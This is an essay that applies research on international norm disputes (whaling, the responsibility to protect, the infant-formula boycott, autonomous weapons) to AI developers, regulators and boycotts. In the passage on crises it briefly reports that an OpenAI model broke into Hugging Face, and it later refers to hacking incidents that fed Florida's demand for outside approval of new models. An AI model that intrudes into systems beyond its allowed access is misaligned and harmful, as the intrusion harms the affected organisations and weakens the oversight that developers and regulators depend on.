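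Governments then argued over almost every use of the norm. After a cyclone struck Myanmar in 2008, the French foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, invoked it because the military rulers were refusing foreign aid. Other governments disagreed, making clear that the norm did not generally cover natural disasters. Russia used similar language to justify its war in Georgia that year and persuaded almost no one. In 2011 the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians in Libya, and critics objected that the intervention had turned into regime change. In response, Brazil proposed "responsibility while protecting", which would place closer limits on those who intervene.

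Deitelhoff and Zimmermann considered the norm healthy because hardly anybody denied that states must protect their people. But a government can endorse the principle in every debate and still find a reason not to apply it in each new crisis, as critics said of the vetoes over Syria. The later book's warning about permanent disputes over application seems important because if each emergency restarts the same argument, people in danger cannot rely on the norm, even if nobody openly rejects it.

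### Defenders of the existing order

Researchers of norms have focused mostly on "norm entrepreneurs", the people and governments that promote new norms. Bloomfield (2015), in *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change*, argued that this gives a biased picture because it neglects cases in which nothing changed. Bloomfield calls defenders of an entrenched order "antipreneurs". Between these two roles are competitor entrepreneurs, who promote a different new norm, and creative resisters, who try to adapt a norm rather than simply block it.

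Defenders of an entrenched order have tactical advantages. A challenger has to build a coalition, agree on a text and get it through every stage, while a defender may need to block it at only one. Defenders can also ask for more evidence, propose further study or wait. Decision rules often help them too. The International Whaling Commission's three-quarters rule helped whalers block a moratorium until 1982, and it has since helped environmentalists, who are now the antipreneurs defending the status quo, to keep the moratorium in place.

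The entrenched order in AI lets a company build and release a model unless a law forbids it, so developers are usually the antipreneurs when somebody demands outside approval. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, observes that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory "even as they oppose any specific proposals in practice". This is a classic way to defend an existing order. But "any" is too strong, since Anthropic supported California's SB 53. Anthropic looked more like a competitor entrepreneur when it drafted a federal bill.

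Defending an existing norm is not enough to gain these advantages. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, its critics were defending the old rule, but they had no vote to block the change. The whaling commission's minority could block a new rule because the procedure gave it that power. A developer's critics get such power only from outside the company, for example through a court order or a law.

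A crisis can also weaken the defenders' position. Chesterman argues that major change in global institutions requires a crisis, citing the creation of the United Nations after the Second World War. The treaty that protects the ozone layer is a partial exception, because governments acted swiftly on it. OpenAI tightened its framework after its model broke into Hugging Face, but one company's revision is a much smaller change than a new international institution.

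### The infant-formula boycott

In all six cases in the book, the challengers had to change what governments did or allowed. The campaign over infant formula is closer to the disputes over AI because its main target was a company. In 1974 the British charity War on Want accused manufacturers of promoting powdered milk in poor countries, where many mothers had no clean water to mix it with or added too much water to make it last. Companies gave away samples and sent sales staff dressed as nurses to visit mothers.

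A Swiss group translated the charity's pamphlet under the title "Nestlé Kills Babies", and Nestlé sued for libel. In 1976 the court imposed small fines on the campaigners but told the company to reconsider its marketing. By then manufacturers had written their own code, which critics thought too weak. American campaigners began a boycott of Nestlé in 1977, asking people to give up its coffee and chocolate because the company did not sell infant formula in the United States. Most boycotters were therefore acting for mothers in other countries and could easily buy another brand.

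The World Health Organization (WHO) and the UN children's agency, UNICEF, brought governments, companies, campaigners and experts together in 1979. Two years later the WHO's member states adopted a code on marketing infant formula by 118 votes to one, with the United States against. The code forbids advertising formula to the public, giving samples to mothers and sending sales staff to them. It is a recommendation, so it binds companies directly only where a country has put it into law.

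In 1984 Nestlé promised to follow the code, and campaigners called off the boycott. They resumed it four years later because they believed the company was still supplying hospitals with free formula. The two sides disagreed about what the code allowed, and the WHO's member states had meanwhile tightened the rule on such supplies. By the WHO's count in 2022, 144 countries had some law based on the code, but only 32 had laws that closely matched it.

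The campaign combined a boycott, which put pressure on Nestlé, with a code that gave the company something definite to accept and gave campaigners a standard for judging whether it had done so. The campaign probably needed both, although the order of events cannot show how much each contributed. The campaigners also did not have to rely on Nestlé's own rules, which the company could have rewritten.

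Dal Mastio and Panizza describe an easier case, the campaign against plastic microbeads in cosmetics. Scientific agreement, activist pressure and the low cost of replacing the beads helped the norm against them spread quickly, though unevenly. Infant formula makers had more to lose than cosmetics companies, since advertising and free samples brought in customers.

### The campaign against autonomous weapons

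Campaigners against autonomous weapons want a treaty to prohibit or restrict weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. Specialists founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009. In 2013 a coalition of nonprofits started the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and a UN expert called for a moratorium. Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under a convention on inhumane weapons. They decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. This gives antipreneurs, who resist new norms, about the strongest position they could have.

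Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, report that negotiators had agreed only on a preliminary working definition of autonomous weapons. They also describe three ways rules for AI can develop: governments may reinterpret existing law, add to it or write a new framework. Opponents of a treaty on autonomous weapons prefer the first and say that the laws of war already cover these weapons. The effect is to prevent a new norm, although this appears to be a dispute about how to apply existing law.

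Campaigners have tried to get round the consensus rule by taking the subject to the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority. In November 2025, 156 countries voted in an Assembly committee for a resolution that looked towards future negotiations, while the United States and Russia voted against it. The Geneva group's mandate ran until a review conference in November 2026, but its task was only to agree on elements of a possible instrument. Even full agreement would have left governments to negotiate the treaty itself, which the UN secretary-general had wanted in place by the end of 2026.

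Dal Mastio and Panizza summarise research by Bode and Huelss, who found that norms can emerge from how armed forces develop, test and deploy autonomous weapons, without public debate or a legal text. Chesterman notes that many governments have quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of these weapons because they sympathise with its defence against Russia. If Bode and Huelss are right, tolerating such deployments helps to make later ones seem normal.

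A treaty without the main military powers might still have some influence. Bloomfield points out that the United States, China, Russia and India opposed the 1997 ban on landmines but later largely followed it. But the United States sent landmines to Ukraine in 2024, and five European countries that border Russia have since left the treaty.

One of the two limits Anthropic refused to drop in its dispute with the Pentagon also concerned lethal autonomous weapons. A supplier can set such a limit by contract without the consent of other states, but the limit covers only that supplier's models.

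### Applying the findings to AI developers

The book does not cover AI developers, so the individual matches in the table are inferences from the cases. Research on AI does support two parts of the comparison. Tallberg and colleagues describe the global forums on AI as overlapping arrangements with no central institution, and Chesterman stresses that a few private companies decide what to build, with which safeguards, and when to release it.

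| Finding | Norm in AI | Challenger | Forum | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes over validity weaken norms | A company should pause alone if safeguards are missing | Anthropic, which had made the promise | Its own leadership | Public criticism |
| Disputes over application can leave norms robust | Chatbots should not harm children | Families and state governments | Courts | Damages, penalties, bad publicity |
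| Unfair procedures radicalise challengers | Developers interpret their own safety rules | Users and watchdog groups | Company feedback channels | Cancelled subscriptions, complaints to regulators |
| Powerful challengers get further | A supplier may limit military use of its model | Pentagon | Contract talks, then courts | Lost contracts, supply-chain designation |
| Defenders of an entrenched order have the advantage | Developers may release models unless a law forbids it | Campaigners and some legislators | Legislatures and courts | New laws or injunctions |
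| An outside code can help a boycott | Developers should refuse mass surveillance and autonomous weapons | QuitGPT | No equivalent of the WHO | Cancelled subscriptions |

According to the first finding, a norm will weaken once people deny that it should bind anyone. But the promise to pause disappeared because Anthropic deleted it while many outsiders still believed in it.

The lawsuits over children fit the theory better. They have mostly concerned how norms apply, and the rules became more detailed while the lawsuits went on, as the theory predicts. Character.AI set new limits for minors, and OpenAI added parental controls. Legal and commercial pressure could have produced the same changes without any shared belief in the norms. Because the first major case ended in a settlement, the same questions can return in the next one.

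If the finding about fairness applies to AI, people whom a company ignores are likely to start denying its right to make the rule. Florida's case against OpenAI doesn't clearly show this happening. The state asked the court to require outside approval for new models almost four months after it sued, but the hacking incidents became public in between, and they explain the new demand at least as well as any frustration with OpenAI's procedures.

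The Pentagon's behaviour counts against a simple version of the finding. It had far better access to Anthropic than most critics get and still turned to threats. Fair procedures may calm challengers that mainly want a hearing, as many African governments seem to have done, but they may have less effect on those that expect to get their way by force.

Power brought results, but it did not remove Anthropic's last two limits. This fits the weak claim that power helps, but not the strong claim that it decides the outcome. Britain had far greater means to use against the slave trade, including a navy that could stop ships at sea.

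The prediction about antipreneurs fits the legislative record well. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, and legislators removed compulsory audits from its successor. Campaigners have to win at every legislative stage, while companies can wait. The same disadvantage should apply to Anthropic in Congress, where it needs a new law if it wants federal rules to override state rules.

The infant formula case suggests that an AI boycott would do better if it asked a developer to accept an existing outside standard. No AI boycott has yet tested this. QuitGPT had demands, but no independent body had written a code that OpenAI could promise to follow, and the campaign mixed limits on surveillance and weapons with objections to political donations. The EU's code of practice might serve for some safety issues, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have already signed it, so campaigners would have to show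 that one of them was breaking it.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The biggest difference is that an AI developer can rewrite its norms alone. The whaling moratorium needed three-quarters of the votes in the International Whaling Commission to pass, and repealing it would take the same majority. Japan could leave the commission, but it could not change the rule for the remaining members on its own.

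Few AI norms were ever settled the way the torture ban was. The UN convention against torture had 173 parties by 2023. By one common test, a norm becomes established when about a third of states accept it, including those essential to making it work. AI companies have endorsed many documents, including the White House commitments, without showing publicly that they meet all the terms. A challenge to such a norm may show that it was never established, rather than that a settled norm is weakening.

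Global agreements on AI could also seem unfair because many countries have not joined them. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN count in which only seven countries had joined all seven of the main international initiatives, and a hundred had joined none. Governments left out of the drafting may later reject the agreements as other people's rules, as several did with whaling. Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and Lesch (2017), in *Unlocking the Agency of the Governed*, criticise research that recognises people's ability to adapt a global norm locally but overlooks their power to change the norm itself. Similarly, users may work around a chatbot's limits without changing the rule, if the company never revises it.

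AI disputes also move much faster. Seven years passed between War on Want's pamphlet and the WHO's code, and 37 between the whaling moratorium and Japan's departure. Anthropic made and withdrew its promise to pause within three years, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days of removing it. A researcher who measures a norm's robustness a few months after a dispute might mistake a temporary retreat for decline, or a quick concession for lasting change.

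Researchers have also reached different conclusions about what makes norms fail. Dal Mastio and Panizza report that Deitelhoff and Zimmermann found the form of the dispute and the norm's place in institutions more important than the challengers' power. Panke and Petersohn, who compared six cases in international security, gave more weight to the challengers' strength relative to the defenders', along with the norm's precision and its place in institutions. Both teams chose their own cases, and half a dozen cases are too few to separate the effects of that many possible causes.

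*International Norm Disputes* covers only six cases, and not all of them provide independent evidence. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann had already used whaling and the Responsibility to Protect to illustrate their argument in 2013, and the project included privateering and the slave trade because those norms had collapsed. That leaves the torture ban and the International Criminal Court, where the challengers differed greatly in power and in what they stood to lose.
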